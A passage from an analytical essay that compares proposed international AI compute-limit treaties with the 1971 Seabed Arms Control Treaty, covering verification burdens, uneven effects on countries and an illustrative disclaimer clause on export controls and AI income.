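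A fixed term could give leverage to countries that were disappointed by a separate treaty. If an AI limit expired unless its members renewed it, each country whose vote mattered could ask for something in return for renewing it. The governments that most wanted the limit would then have to bargain over the other issues they had kept out of the treaty at the start.

### Where the seabed comparison breaks down

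The people proposing AI treaties did not use the seabed as their model for separation. *If Anyone Builds It* cites nuclear, chemical and naval agreements among its precedents, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists others that scholars use, from civil aviation to the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The Seabed Arms Control Treaty is on neither list, nor is it among the agreements that Finke surveys. The Mars paper discusses seabed mining, but for lessons about space. The comparison between AI safety and the seabed arms ban therefore has no expert support, and it fails in several respects.

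Weapons and minerals on the seabed were separate things, so a government could give up nuclear mines there and still extract nickel. AI can't be divided this way, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also train one that designs medicines, and a single general model may be both dangerous and able to design medicines. A limit on training above a certain size would therefore also restrict commercial products.

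Such a limit affects countries differently. Suppose country A has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when the agreement begins, and country B has no model trained with more than 10^23. Under the rules in the MIRI agreement, A may keep running its model and selling access to it. B may train a new model with up to 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what A used, if the inspectors approve.

Better methods might let B catch up. At the historical rate of improvement, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match A's after a little more than four years. But Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods, since the same progress could let someone build superintelligence with a small cluster. This restriction would preserve A's lead, even if nobody intended it to. A would also have to stop improving, but it could keep earning money from what it has.

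Another difference is that the seabed was still free of nuclear weapons in 1971, whereas companies already sell frontier AI to customers who depend on it. By 2025, some developers had used more than the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount.

They answer that governments have previously agreed to limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the two superpowers to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. These are better precedents for an AI limit than the seabed treaty. But scrapping warships and warheads saved governments the money they spent on keeping them, while AI companies would have to give up future income.

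Superintelligence itself looks more like the seabed missiles of 1968, since it does not exist yet. A treaty that banned only superintelligence would take no product off the market. But nobody knows which training run would create it, so the drafts ban large runs and some kinds of research as a precaution, and those are the activities with economic value.

Checking compliance would also be more intrusive. Parties to the seabed treaty could observe an installation from outside, but inspectors for an AI agreement would need to know what computation was running inside a data centre. Under the MIRI agreement, developers would have to show inspectors the training code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Those are among a company's most valuable secrets, so even a neutral treaty would involve a commercial risk.

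The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues avoids some of these problems. A company that expected its models to pass the audits would lose only the cost of testing and some confidentiality. Countries that disagreed about sharing AI profits could still accept the treaty, much as countries with different maritime claims accepted the seabed ban. The treaty would stop resembling the seabed ban when the auditors first ordered a pause, since the pause might greatly harm one country and help its competitors.

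### What could an AI disclaimer clause cover?

Article XI of Miotti's draft is a little like a disclaimer. Under it, nothing in the treaty affects a government's right to regulate smaller models, or to add rules for larger ones that "do not interfere with the obligations provided for by the Treaty". The article protects a government's freedom to regulate rather than its position in a dispute with another country. But its condition that added rules not interfere with treaty obligations is the kind of exception that Goldblat found lacking in Article IV of the seabed treaty.

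The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any proposal. It follows Article IV, adds an exception for the treaty's own obligations, and borrows the Antarctic Treaty's rule on conduct:

> Except where this Agreement imposes an obligation, nothing in it supports or prejudices any State's position on:
>
> (a) export controls on chips, chip-making equipment or AI models;
>
> (b) the ownership of models, data, designs and methods;
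>
> (c) claims to income from AI, or to access to AI systems or computing power.
>
> Nothing that a Party does or permits in order to comply with this Agreement is evidence of its position on these questions.

The words "any State" also cover countries that do not sign, which Article IV left out.

The clause could be useful for export controls. Suppose the United States and China joined a treaty with the chip rules of *If Anyone Builds It*. A Chinese company orders American chips for a monitored facility, and the agency approves the sale, but the United States refuses an export licence. The agency's rule does not oblige anyone to sell. China might still argue that by accepting the rule, the United States had conceded that sales between members were safe. The disclaimer would defeat that argument, but China could still challenge the controls on other grounds.

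Leaving the dispute over export controls open would also let the United States keep withholding chips from China for as long as the dispute lasted. On the seabed, by contrast, leaving a dispute open usually let each side carry on as before, whether that meant sailing through a strait or protesting about it. China might therefore see a neutral clause on export controls as a victory for the United States and demand a promise of chips before signing.

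Paragraph (b) would stop a government from claiming that a company had given up its trade secrets by opening its code to inspectors, but an inspector who saw a clever training method would still know it. Canada had the same problem with foreign ships on its continental shelf. Other articles would have to provide the practical protection. Scher and colleagues would log inspectors' access to data and forbid them to remove any of it, and *If Anyone Builds It* would deny members access to models they had not trained unless the owner agreed.

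Paragraph (c) is closest to the original seabed clause. China and the United States could both sign, with China still calling AI the common wealth of humanity and the United States still rejecting the idea. A group of poor countries would still have to persuade somebody to pay into a fund from AI profits, but they could propose one later without being told that they had given up their claim by accepting a treaty that did not mention it.

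The clause could not leave open anything that the limit has to decide in order to work:

| Question | Why the treaty has to answer it |
|---|---|
| How large may a training run be? | Without a number there is no limit, and each number suits some countries better than others |
| May owners keep using models above the limit? | Allowing it preserves their lead, and forbidding it takes away a product |
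| Who may train above the limit for safe purposes? | Each exemption gives somebody a commercial advantage |
| May countries outside the treaty buy chips? | Selling to them weakens the limit, and refusing holds back their industries |

Exemptions would probably cause the most frequent quarrels. For example, a group of Brazilian hospitals might want to train a medical model above the limit. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could authorise it, but the United States or China could veto the decision, even to benefit its own medical companies. Under If Anyone Builds It, the hospitals would need the support of two-thirds of the council, or ten votes if all 15 members took part. In either case somebody has to decide, and Brazil could not use a disclaimer to train the model in the meantime.
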